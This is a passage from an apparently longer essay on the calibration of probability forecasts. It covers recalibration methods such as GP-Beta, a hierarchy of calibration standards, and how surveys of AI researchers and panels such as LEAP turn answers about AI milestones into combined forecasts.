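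A Gaussian process then estimates *a*, *b* and *c* as functions of the forecast's mean and variance. This statistical method learns an unknown function by assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. Here, two forecasts count as similar if their means are close together relative to their widths. The process starts from the map that leaves forecasts unchanged, departs from it as the data require, and is fitted to give a low log loss. Because the exact calculation is too slow for large datasets, Song and colleagues summarise the training data with 8 to 64 artificial points.

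They first tried the method on 360 made-up data points. Half of the points follow a rising line and the other half stay around zero, both with some noise. Ordinary linear regression fits one line between the two groups and puts a single bell curve around it. On the right, where the groups are far apart, the bell curve peaks where there are hardly any data. The global recalibration map of Kuleshov and colleagues changed almost nothing, because the regression was already close to globally calibrated. GP-Beta recovered the two humps using only the bell curves and the outcomes.

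Song and colleagues then ran it on six public datasets, with between 442 and 19,735 examples each, and four kinds of model: linear regression, Bayesian ridge regression, a neural network and Gaussian process regression. They kept a quarter of each dataset for testing. These are some of the log losses, with 64 artificial points for GP-Beta:

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Global map | GP-Beta |
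|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Boston house prices | 3.04 | 3.20 | 2.83 |
| Linear regression, forest fires | 1.94 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| Gaussian process, diabetes | 5.43 | 5.74 | 5.43 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 7.30 | 6.08 | 5.44 |
| Neural network, energy | 18.09 | 7.10 | 5.25 |

GP-Beta had a lower log loss than the uncorrected model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the same log loss in two and a higher one in two. The gains were largest for the neural network, whose original distributions were often very poor. Many of the other gains were only a few hundredths, and the published results have no margins of error.

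Log loss somewhat overstates GP-Beta's advantage over the global map. The global map gave a worse log loss than no correction in 17 of the 24 cases, partly because isotonic regression produces a map with steps. Steps in a cumulative curve make the density jagged, and log loss depends only on the density at the observed outcome. Steps can also improve the log loss. In one case on the forest fire data, where about half of the outcomes are zero, the global map got a far better log loss than any other method, and Song and colleagues suspect that a step happened to land on or near zero. The quantile penalty is less sensitive to steps. Under that penalty, GP-Beta still beat the global map in 18 of the 24 cases, but on the energy data, the largest set, it did worse with three of the four models.

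None of these numbers directly measures local calibration. Song and colleagues use log loss as a proxy. They reason that the refinement loss is fixed once the original model is trained, so any improvement in log loss must come from calibration.

*Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff, 2022) points out that a curve corrected by GP-Beta can have any shape, whereas some uses, such as tracking a moving object between video frames, need a standard distribution like a bell curve. Its alternative keeps the bell curve and uses a Gaussian process to adjust only the width. In the paper's tests on software that locates objects in images, the simple global map was good enough for getting quantiles correct on average, so the Gaussian-process methods are useful only to someone who needs more than that.

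### Estimating the outcome from the forecast

Kuleshov and Deshpande treat recalibration as an ordinary prediction problem. If we could estimate the distribution of outcomes given that the forecaster issued *F*, we could issue that distribution instead. The new forecast would be locally calibrated, because all the original forecasts replaced by the same distribution would have outcomes that follow it.

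Because *F* is a whole curve, Kuleshov and Deshpande summarize it with a few numbers, usually its nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. A small neural network takes these numbers and a level, such as 75%, and returns a corrected quantile at that level. They train the network with the quantile penalty on past forecasts and outcomes that were not used to build the original model. GP-Beta is a special case of this scheme that uses the mean and variance as the summary and a Gaussian process instead of the network.

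A LEAP forecast would fit this format, since its 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are already a short list of numbers. But the data needed for the correction is missing, and Kuleshov and Deshpande used up to 500 past outcomes for it alone, which they describe as relatively few.

In one illustration, a neural network forecasts a time series, and half of the outcomes fall outside its 90% intervals. The global map relabels the 99% intervals as 90% intervals, which makes every 90% interval wider. The local correction widens only the intervals that were already wide and leaves the narrow ones unchanged. Both corrections reach 90% coverage, but the local one produces narrower intervals on average.

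They also prove that if the network's estimates converge on the true distributions as the data grow, the calibration loss goes to zero and the total loss ends up no higher than before the correction. They give no such guarantee for sharpness, which they expect to get worse, because an overconfident forecaster has to become less sharp to become calibrated.

Their experiments cover eight datasets and three kinds of model. Compared with GP-Beta, the average quantile penalty was lower in 18 of the 24 cases, equal in five and higher in one, although many of the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error. By far the biggest gain came from linear regression on a dataset about yachts:

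| Correction | Average quantile penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 2.43 |
| Global map | 2.37 |
| GP-Beta | 1.27 |
| Density estimation | 0.35 |

With a Bayesian neural network on a dataset about computer processors, Kuleshov and Deshpande's method had a penalty of 31.3, against 28.6 for the global map, so their claim that it was never worse than the earlier methods isn't quite right. They conclude that local calibration may be easier to get than people thought. That seems fair for machine-learning models with hundreds of outcomes to learn from.

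### The forecaster who never changes the forecast

Local calibration still doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can tell one question from another. The climatological forecaster from the weather simulation always issues the same distribution, so sorting puts every occasion in one group, and the outcomes in that group follow the forecast. Gneiting and Resin use this forecaster as an example of auto-calibration.

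With our two kinds of benchmark, the equivalent forecast spreads 50% of its probability evenly over scores from 20 to 40 and the other 50% evenly over scores from 60 to 80. The density at every outcome is 1/40, so the log loss is 3.69, the same as for the forecaster whose medians were always wrong.

| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the benchmarks, with wrong distributions | 0.69 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
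| Always issues the long-run distribution | 0 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| Separates the benchmarks, after local correction | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The constant forecaster meets the strictest calibration standard and the other forecaster fails it badly, but I would choose the second if I could keep only one. That forecaster has noticed something real about the benchmarks, and past outcomes are enough to correct the miscalibration. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) notes that stronger calibration generally goes with better scores, and this case is an exception.

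Tsyplakov explains that calibration is always relative to some information. Local calibration uses only the information in the forecast itself, and a constant forecast contains none. A stricter condition requires the forecast to match the distribution of outcomes given everything the forecaster knew. A forecaster who knew whether each benchmark was mature or new, but issued the same distribution for all of them, would fail this test. But an evaluator must know what the forecaster knew to apply it, and an evaluator with different information may judge the same forecasts differently.

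Even the constant forecaster needs to know the long-run distribution, which is hard in a field where benchmark scores a few years apart can look nothing alike. Where such a distribution does exist, a forecaster who always issues it can conceal how much they don't know. Tsyplakov constructs a series whose values follow a standard normal distribution overall, while each one depends on the value before it through a complicated rule, plus a little noise. A forecaster who always issues the standard normal is locally calibrated and passes the usual tests on PIT values. Someone who knew the rule could issue far narrower distributions and get a much better score from any sensible proper scoring rule, but nobody could tell this from the constant forecaster's record alone.

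## Standards between global and local calibration

Local calibration is hard to check because forecasters seldom issue the same distribution twice. A forecaster who divides the future into five periods and assigns probabilities in steps of 10% can issue 1,001 different distributions, and each one needs its own group of outcomes. With ten periods there are 92,378. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, say that the number of examples needed to adjust predictions to meet local calibration grows exponentially with the number of categories.

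The probability assigned to any one period can take only 11 values, from 0% to 100%, so several weaker standards sort forecasts by one feature of the curve at a time.

### From the whole curve to no sorting

Resin and colleagues arrange the standards in a hierarchy. These are the main ones, strictest first, with formulas for curves without jumps.

| Level | Standard | What we sort forecasts by | Condition |
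|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Distribution calibration | The whole curve *F* | P(*Y* ≤ *y* given *F*) = *F*(*y*) for every *y* |
| Middle | Conditional quantile calibration | The stated *p* quantile | P(*Y* ≤ *F*⁻¹(*p*) given *F*⁻¹(*p*)) = *p* for every *p* |
| Middle | Threshold calibration | The stated probability *F*(*t*) | P(*Y* ≤ *t* given *F*(*t*)) = *F*(*t*) for every *t* |
| Bottom | Global quantile calibration | Nothing | P(*Y* ≤ *F*⁻¹(*p*)) = *p* for every *p* |
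| Bottom | Marginal calibration | Nothing | P(*Y* ≤ *t*) = average of *F*(*t*), for every *t* |

To check conditional quantile calibration, we group forecasts that put a chosen quantile, such as the median, at the same value. Among forecasts with a median of 40 points, half of the actual scores should be 40 or less. To check threshold calibration, we group forecasts that give the same cumulative probability at a chosen score or date. Among forecasts that give a 30% probability to scores of 40 or less, 30% of the actual scores should be 40 or less.

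Distribution calibration implies both middle standards, conditional quantile calibration and threshold calibration. For example, forecasts with a median of 40 can be divided into smaller groups that each share the same full distribution. If half of the outcomes fall below 40 in every smaller group, then half do overall. Similarly, averaging over all the groups used by each middle standard shows that conditional quantile calibration implies global quantile calibration and that threshold calibration implies marginal calibration.

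The two middle standards are often equivalent. If a curve rises steadily, its median is 40 exactly when it gives a 50% probability to scores of 40 or less, so both methods of sorting produce the same groups. Gneiting and Resin prove this equivalence when all the curves are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range and the forecaster chooses from a countable list of them, as anyone who rounds their answers does.

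Forecasts can meet either threshold calibration or conditional quantile calibration without meeting the other when their cumulative distribution functions have jumps. For an outcome with only three possible values, Resin and colleagues construct forecasts that are threshold calibrated, although outcomes fall at or below the stated median only 46% of the time. In another example, the forecasts satisfy conditional quantile calibration but not marginal calibration.

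### Passing every weaker standard

Even when both middle standards hold, the distributions can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster issues two forecasts of benchmark scores equally often, with the probability spread evenly within each band. (These numbers are invented.)

| | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A, stated | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Forecast A, actual | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
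| Forecast B, stated | 25% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Forecast B, actual | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Up to a score of 40, the two stated curves are identical, so sorting by a threshold or quantile in that range puts A and B in the same group, where their errors cancel. For example, the score falls under 20 in 40% of cases when the forecaster states A and 10% when the forecaster states B, which averages to the stated 25%. Above 40 the curves differ, so sorting separates them, but both cumulative curves are correct in that range. The forecaster therefore meets both middle standards and both bottom ones. Only sorting by the whole curve reveals that A understates the chance of a score under 20 by 15 percentage points.

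The example follows one by Gneiting and Resin, who also use two equally common curves that are identical up to a point. In their table of examples for numerical outcomes, Resin and colleagues list it as meeting every standard except distribution calibration.

**Isotonic calibration** lies between the top and middle levels. It excuses some errors when the outcomes run against the order of the forecasts. Forecast B always gives high scores at least as much probability as A does, so we would expect higher scores after B. If we swap the first two actual figures in each row, scores under 20 follow A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time, which is the opposite of what we would expect. If we require higher forecasts to go with higher outcomes, the best we can do is pool the two groups, which gives 25% for each, as the forecasts stated. The swapped version is therefore isotonically calibrated. The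 original is not, because its outcomes already follow the expected order, so they are not pooled. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* notes that isotonic calibration implies both middle standards, and that it is equivalent to distribution calibration whenever outcomes follow the order of the forecasts.

### Another definition of threshold calibration

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, use the same name for a stricter standard:

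P(*F*(*Y*) ≤ *c* given *F*(*t*) ≤ *α*) = *c* for every *t*, *α* and *c*.

One version of threshold calibration groups all the forecasts that assign a probability of at most *α* to outcomes at or below *t*, and requires the PIT values in that group to be uniform. It checks every quantile of the forecasts in the group, whereas ordinary threshold calibration checks only the probability at *t*.

Sahoo and colleagues studied decisions based on forecasts. For example, a hospital could book a new patient whenever a current patient seems likely to leave within three days. Before adopting such a rule, the hospital can use the forecasts to estimate the average cost of its mistakes. Sahoo and colleagues call the difference between the estimated and actual average cost the *reliability gap*. When forecasts of hospital stays were only globally calibrated, the estimate was too low for some rules and too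 high for others. They prove, as their main result, that the gap is zero for every rule and cost of this kind if and only if the forecasts meet the stricter standard.

Ordinary threshold calibration is enough if the decision and the loss depend on the same threshold *t*. The decision is based on the stated probability at *t*, and among forecasts with that probability, the event happens as often as stated. Threshold calibration may not be enough when the decision depends on one threshold and the loss on another. Suppose a company prepares for a powerful system whenever a forecast gives at least a 30% chance of a score above 60, and its preparations are wasted if the score is under 20. In our example, the company acts on forecast B and never on A. It expects to waste its preparations 25% of the time but wastes them 10% of the time.

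Forecasts A and B therefore fail the stricter standard, which Gneiting and Resin call "strong threshold calibration". They use an example with four partly overlapping curves, instead of two, to show that this standard is still weaker than distribution calibration. From here on, *threshold calibration* means the ordinary version in the table.

### Which standard fits which question

Surveys about AI rarely collect a whole curve, and the form of the question determines which standard we can check.

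The answer to "In what year is the chance 50%?" is a median, and the relevant standard is conditional quantile calibration. Half of the milestones with a median of 2040, for example, should have happened by the end of 2040. Survey data that include only medians can be used to check calibration only at the 50% level. The answer to "What is the chance within ten years?" is a cumulative probability, and the relevant standard is threshold calibration. One in five milestones given a 20% chance should happen within ten years.

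Both standards depend on which answers count as the same, and deciding that requires a common scale. Suppose a panel gave a median of 2025 for 20 milestones in a 2005 survey and for another 20 in a 2015 survey. By the end of 2025, 14 of the first 20 milestones and 6 of the second 20 had happened. Calendar year puts all 40 forecasts in one group, and half of the milestones in it happened in time. Waiting time separates the forecasts into two groups. The 20-year medians were too late, since 70% of those milestones happened in time, and the 10-year medians were too early, since only 30% did.

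Resin and colleagues prove that applying the same increasing function to all the forecasts and outcomes preserves every standard in the table. We could therefore count years from 1956 or take logarithms of all the benchmark scores. The proof doesn't cover converting calendar years to waiting times, because that subtracts 2005 from some forecasts and 2015 from others.

Global quantile calibration still applies when forecasts are in different units, because PIT values have no units. Applying the standards between global and local calibration first requires a reason to treat 31 points and 31 years as comparable.

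Grouping all forecasts of "20%" together regardless of horizon can hide miscalibration. Suppose 10% of the milestones given a 20% chance of happening within five years do so, and 30% of those given a 20% chance within twenty years do. With equal numbers of each, 20% of the combined group happen in time, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated. Combining horizons is a legitimate way to check a series of yes/no forecasts, but it doesn't establish threshold calibration, which has to hold separately at five years and at twenty.

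### When the answer is yes or no

For a yes-or-no question such as "Will it happen by the end of 2027?", the whole forecast is a single probability. Grouping forecasts by their whole distribution then means grouping them by that probability, so distribution calibration reduces to the rule that, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. We can check this with a **reliability diagram**, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

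Threshold calibration becomes the same condition, as does uniformity of the randomised PIT values, which for other outcomes is only a global property.

Some standards remain weaker for yes/no questions. Marginal calibration requires only that the average stated probability match how often the events happen overall. Conditional quantile calibration is also too lenient, because the quantiles of a yes/no forecast can only be "yes" or "no". The inequalities that Resin and colleagues derive for this case imply that a forecaster would pass by giving 20% to events that never happen and 80% to events that always happen. We should therefore check the probabilities for yes/no questions rather than the quantiles.

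If a date forecast is reduced to a yes/no question about whether the milestone happens by the end of 2027, every question has an answer by then, even for milestones that haven't happened. The local standard also needs only one diagram. Resin and colleagues note that for numerical outcomes, even the middle standards need many.

This leaves most of the date distribution untested. Two forecasters who both give a milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2027 contribute the same point to the diagram, even if one puts the remaining 70% on the following three years and the other puts it after 2060 or on "never". The diagram also doesn't show how each forecaster divided the 30% among the years before the cutoff.

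A second cutoff, at the end of 2030, would distinguish these two forecasters. Each added cutoff tests threshold calibration at one more date. But even if the diagram for every date were perfect, the forecasts could still have errors like those in A and B, because each diagram evaluates one point on the curve separately from the others.

### Sorting by the question itself

The UK Met Office's website used to give two explanations of an 80% chance of rain, which Silva Filho and colleagues quote. The first was that it should rain on about 80% of the days for which the Met Office says 80%. The second was that it should rain on about 80% of the days when the weather conditions are like tomorrow's. The first groups days by the forecast, like every standard in the table, while the second groups them by the weather. A forecaster can satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

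Suppose a forecaster always gives the same forecast, uniform from 20 to 60, for two equally common kinds of benchmark. Scores are uniform from 20 to 40 on the first kind and from 40 to 60 on the second. The forecaster meets distribution calibration exactly, but for each kind, half of the forecast's probability falls on scores that never occur. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which conditioning on a prediction pools the distributions of all the cases that received it into a mixture.

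This kind of calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of next year's benchmarks are of the first kind, 80% of the scores will be between 20 and 40. The forecast gives that range a probability of only 50%, so the forecaster would become miscalibrated without changing the forecast.

To rule this out, we can require calibration within each group of questions:

P(*Y* ≤ *y* given *F* and group *g*) = *F*(*y*) for every *y* and every group *g*.

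A forecaster who meets this condition stays calibrated no matter how the mix of those groups changes. When the groups come from a large collection and may overlap, computer scientists call the requirement **multicalibration**. A question about a new mathematics benchmark might belong to the groups "mathematics", "new benchmarks" and "asked in 2025", and the forecasts would have to be calibrated within each group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives a definition for yes/no events in which ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group that contains everything. Researchers have extended the idea to means and quantiles. The stricter standard of Sahoo and colleagues also requires calibration on overlapping groups, but its groups depend on the content of the forecast rather than the subject of the question.

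Someone has to choose the groups, using only information available before the outcome. No honest forecaster could be calibrated on the group "benchmarks that scored surprisingly well", because membership depends on the outcome. The evaluator also needs to know which group each question belongs to. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports experiments in which a correction method that could not use the variable that defines the groups did not fully remove the errors within them.

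Gneiting and Resin leave such conditions out of their hierarchy because they follow a principle that the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984. Under this principle, we should judge forecasts only by comparing them with outcomes, without considering how the forecaster produced them. The advantage is that two evaluators with the same record will reach the same verdict. But the record for the uniform forecasts would look perfect to both, even though someone who had labelled the benchmarks by kind would see the problem immediately.

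If we keep dividing the groups, each question eventually has a group of its own. Calibration would then mean that the forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matched the true distribution for that question alone. It isn't obvious what this distribution would be. If the circumstances fixed the score in advance, the only correct forecast would put all its probability on that score.

The claim would also be nearly impossible to test. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) addresses this problem for a statistical method that forecasts the values of a fixed but unknown function. No single result can refute a forecast that rules nothing out, so the paper defines calibration over points drawn at random from a stated distribution, and the forecasts can then be tested on a fresh sample. Forecasters of AI milestones have no such distribution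 because question writers choose what to ask.

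## How survey answers become distributions

Respondents to AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers type three numbers into text boxes, whereas every standard described so far applies to a probability curve. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's numbers and then combine the curves. The published forecast depends partly on how they do both.

### From three numbers to a forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

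Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years, which were the median answers. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve for quantities that can't be negative, with one adjustable number for its shape and another for its scale. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years fits these answers well, since it reaches 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53.

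Grace and colleagues then averaged the heights of all respondents' curves at each year. The averaged curve for the task question reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

### The curve and the fitting penalty

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can go through any two of a respondent's points but usually misses the third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, measured how much this matters in the 2023 answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, with odds 777 times the respondent's own.

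The fitting penalty helps to explain such misses. The earlier analyses chose the curve with the smallest squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. Under this rule, fitting a stated 90% as 99.98% adds only about 0.01 to the penalty, the same as fitting a stated 50% as 60%. A curve can therefore fit two points exactly and miss the third badly with only a small penalty.

Adamczewski prefers log loss, which for a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q* is

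−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)].

Log loss rises 0.02 above its minimum when the fitted curve gives 60% where the respondent said 50%, and 0.53, about 26 times as much, when it gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90%. In curves fitted with log loss, neither the 10% nor the 90% point was ignored any longer.

He also replaced the gamma family with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change affected the combined forecast much, nor did using several other families of curves. He suspects this is because most of the original fits were good enough, but he doesn't fully understand it.

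### The mean or the median

The rule for combining respondents matters much more. The raw probabilities from the 2023 survey show this without any curve fitting. The table includes a question about when machines will be able to do every occupation, which went to fewer respondents.

| Chance that machines can do | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every task within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
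| Every task within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| Every task within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| Every occupation within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| Every occupation within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| Every occupation within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

A minority of respondents gave high probabilities for the occupation question, which pulled up the mean but hardly affected the median. At later dates, when most respondents are nearly certain that the milestone will have happened, a few doubters pull the mean down. The median curve therefore starts lower than the mean curve, ends higher and is steeper in between, so it appears to show less uncertainty.

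Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work, because nothing limits how large an answer can be. The mean answer for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 1,310 years, and the median was 20.

For an odd number of continuous, rising curves, taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski expected the two methods to agree but had no proof. The median probability in 2050 is at least 30% exactly when most of the curves have reached 30% by 2050, which is also exactly when the median of their 30% years is 2050 or earlier. With an even number of curves, we have to average the middle two answers, so the two methods can differ.

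A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary average. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%. However, a single answer of 0% forces the result to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses flexible curves, the median, and equal weight on the two questions. The first two rows of this table use gamma curves and the mean.

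| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues give 2116, not 2110, as the middle year for occupations. The 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart in the last row, compared with 79 for tasks alone and 792 for occupations alone. The flexible curves contribute very little to this. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly because it works the same way in both directions.

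The combined curve also hides much disagreement. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of the individual curves are below 1% at that date and another quarter are above 60%. The 95% confidence band in the survey's published graphs measures only how precisely the sample estimates the average curve, so it narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before.

### Asking for a year or a probability

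The same question gets later forecasts when it asks for probabilities. These are the median answers about machines doing every task:

| Years after the survey | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking for years produced earlier dates than asking for probabilities.

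The difference between asking for a probability and asking for a year is also large for narrower milestones. When respondents gave the chance that machines could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those who instead gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% said 2043 or earlier.

The difference between tasks and occupations is even bigger. The occupation forecast was 69 years later than the task forecast, though it ought to be at least as early, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The questions also differed in that only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

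Adamczewski treats the survey's questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question, partly because readers tend to remember only one of the answers. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two results, and six of those reported only the result for tasks.

The gap remains in the fourth round of the survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the 50% dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates are earlier than in 2023, but they are 56 years apart.

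### Why both curves can't be right

Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the two formats at random, so on average the groups should know the same things about AI. Given the same knowledge, the probability that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years can't be both 50% and 30%, so at least one of the curves is wrong.

Two forecasters can disagree and both be calibrated when they have different information. In the weather simulation, the ideal and climatological forecasters gave different forecasts and were both calibrated, but only the ideal one knew the state of the atmosphere. Asking respondents for a year instead of a probability gives them no information about AI, so the change of format doesn't justify a different forecast in the same way.

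A consistent gap also means that the two formats can't both be globally calibrated. Suppose that, for every milestone, the curve from respondents who gave probabilities is later than the curve from those who gave years. The later curve is lower at every date, so its PIT value is smaller whenever the milestone happens. Global calibration requires uniform PIT values, which average 0.5, and the two formats' values can't both average 0.5 if one format's are always smaller.

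The survey combines the two formats, which produces a curve between them. But both formats could be wrong, and the correct curve could be earlier or later than either.

### What LEAP and Metaculus ask for

LEAP avoids some of the curve fitting by reporting the quantiles that panelists gave. Its 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles divide the possible outcomes into four bins, each with a probability of 25%. The AI Impacts survey's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles also make four bins, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

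The AI Impacts format gives more information about unlikely outcomes, but checking its calibration takes more forecasts. If 40 LEAP forecasts resolve, we expect ten outcomes in each bin. With the AI Impacts quantiles, we expect only four in each outer bin, so a difference of one or two outcomes is a large proportion of the bin's total.

If respondents give probabilities for fixed years, the bin edges stay the same and the probabilities vary. The median answers on the task question put 10% in the first ten years, 20% in the next ten, 20% in the twenty after that and 50% later.

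Forecasters on Metaculus enter a whole density, so there are no gaps between quantiles to fill. Each end of the range can be closed or open. The outcome cannot fall beyond a closed end, which makes sense for a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Most date questions need an open end, which allows some probability outside the range.

Even then, the forecaster gives only the total probability beyond an open end of the range. If someone puts 30% probability after the last year of the range and the event happens after that year, we know only that the PIT value is between 0.7 and 1.

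### Tails that nobody stated

We can check global calibration at the stated quantiles using only the numbers forecasters gave, by counting how many outcomes fall into each bin. A full PIT histogram or a check of distribution calibration needs the rest of the curve, which an analyst has to supply for most surveys.

For FrontierMath, LEAP's experts gave a median of 31% and a 75% quantile of 41.3%. They did not say how the remaining 25% of probability is distributed among higher scores. An analyst might spread it evenly between 41.3% and 100%, or fit the upper half of a bell curve to the two stated quantiles.

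| | Spread evenly | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 88% | 56% |
| PIT value if the score is 60% | 0.83 | 0.97 |

A score of 60% would be fairly ordinary under the first analyst's curve but very surprising under the second's. At 80%, the first curve has about 28 times the density of the second, a difference of 3.3 in log loss, even though both curves match the experts' answers exactly. LEAP's own scoring rule for quantiles avoids this problem because it uses only the stated quantiles and the outcome.

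The analyst has even more influence when respondents give low probabilities for fixed years. For every occupation, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. That leaves 90% of the probability after the last date in the question. A gamma curve that fits the 2% and 10% answers has a median of about 158 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, has a median of about 229 years with the same two answers. Their 80% quantiles are about 280 and 620 years. (At 10 years, both curves give less than 1%, so the first answer doesn't help to choose between them.)

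Adamczewski found that the choice of curve has little effect on the combined forecast, so it matters little for a headline date. The finding doesn't extend to the local calibration of individual respondents, which depends on the curve fitted to each person's answers.

We can do a weaker local check using only the stated answers. Among forecasts with the same three quantiles, the share of outcomes in each of the four bins should match its stated probability. This would catch the forecaster whose errors on mature and new benchmarks cancelled overall. But it would miss any error inside a bin, and for LEAP the top bin contains a quarter of the probability.

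### Averaging calibrated forecasters

Even if every member of a panel is perfectly calibrated, the average of their probabilities usually isn't.

For example, a milestone might depend on whether a laboratory gets enough computing power and whether a new training method works. These two events are independent, and each has a 50% chance. The milestone has a 90% chance if both happen, a 50% chance if only one does and a 10% chance if neither does. One forecaster knows whether the laboratory will get the computing power, and the other knows whether the method works.

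The milestone happens in (90% + 50%)/2 = 70% of cases when the computing power is available and in 30% of cases when it isn't. The first forecaster therefore says 70% or 30%, and both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

| What goes well | Forecasts | Average forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% and 70% | 70% | 90% |
| One | 70% and 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 30% and 30% | 30% | 10% |

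The average of people's probabilities is too close to 50%. If two people reach 70% from different evidence, their combined probability should be higher than 70%, but any sensible average, including the median and the geometric mean of the odds, is still 70%.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that the problem is general. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be two calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event, and let *Y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For two forecasts with equal weight, the argument takes three steps:

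1. Because each forecast is calibrated, the average of *YP*₁ equals the average of *P*₁², and likewise for *P*₂.
2. Let *M* = (*P*₁ + *P*₂)/2 be the combined forecast. If *M* were calibrated, the average of *YM* would equal the average of *M*².
3. But the first step makes the average of *YM* equal to the average of (*P*₁² + *P*₂²)/2, which exceeds the average of *M*² by a quarter of the average of (*P*₁ − *P*₂)².

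The average of two calibrated forecasters' probabilities is itself calibrated only if the two always agree. Ranjan and Gneiting suggest correcting the average with a recalibration map, which for AI milestones would need to be fitted to a record of resolved forecasts.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) show in *Combining predictive distributions* that the same thing happens to whole distributions. The averaged curve's height at the outcome is the average of the individual curves' heights, so the combined PIT value is the average of the individual PIT values. If each forecaster's PIT values are uniform, their averages cluster closer to 0.5 unless the forecasters always have the same PIT value. The histogram of the combined PIT values then has a hump in the middle, which means the combined distribution is too wide.

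Suppose that a benchmark's gain over a year is the sum of a gain from computing power and a gain from better algorithms, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knows the first gain and the other knows the second. Each issues a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the gain they know about, and each is locally calibrated. Their PIT values are independent, because each depends only on the gain that the forecaster doesn't know. This is how often the outcome falls inside the combined intervals:

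| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 75% | 99% |
| Averaging quantiles | 66% | 98% |

Averaging the probabilities does preserve marginal calibration, which only constrains averages.

Averaging quantiles gives narrower intervals here because the distance between the two forecasts doesn't widen the result, which is another bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, halfway between the originals. Taking the median of quantiles has a similar effect in larger panels. If five people issue curves of the same shape and width but with different centres, the median of their quantiles is the middle person's curve, no matter how far apart the others are. When the shapes differ, the median can combine quantiles from several people, but it still doesn't add their disagreement to the width.

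### Disagreement on the LEAP panel

This difference is large for LEAP. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from people's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. When we average probabilities, the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If the two parts are equal, the combined distribution has twice the variance of a typical expert's distribution and about 1.4 times the standard deviation.

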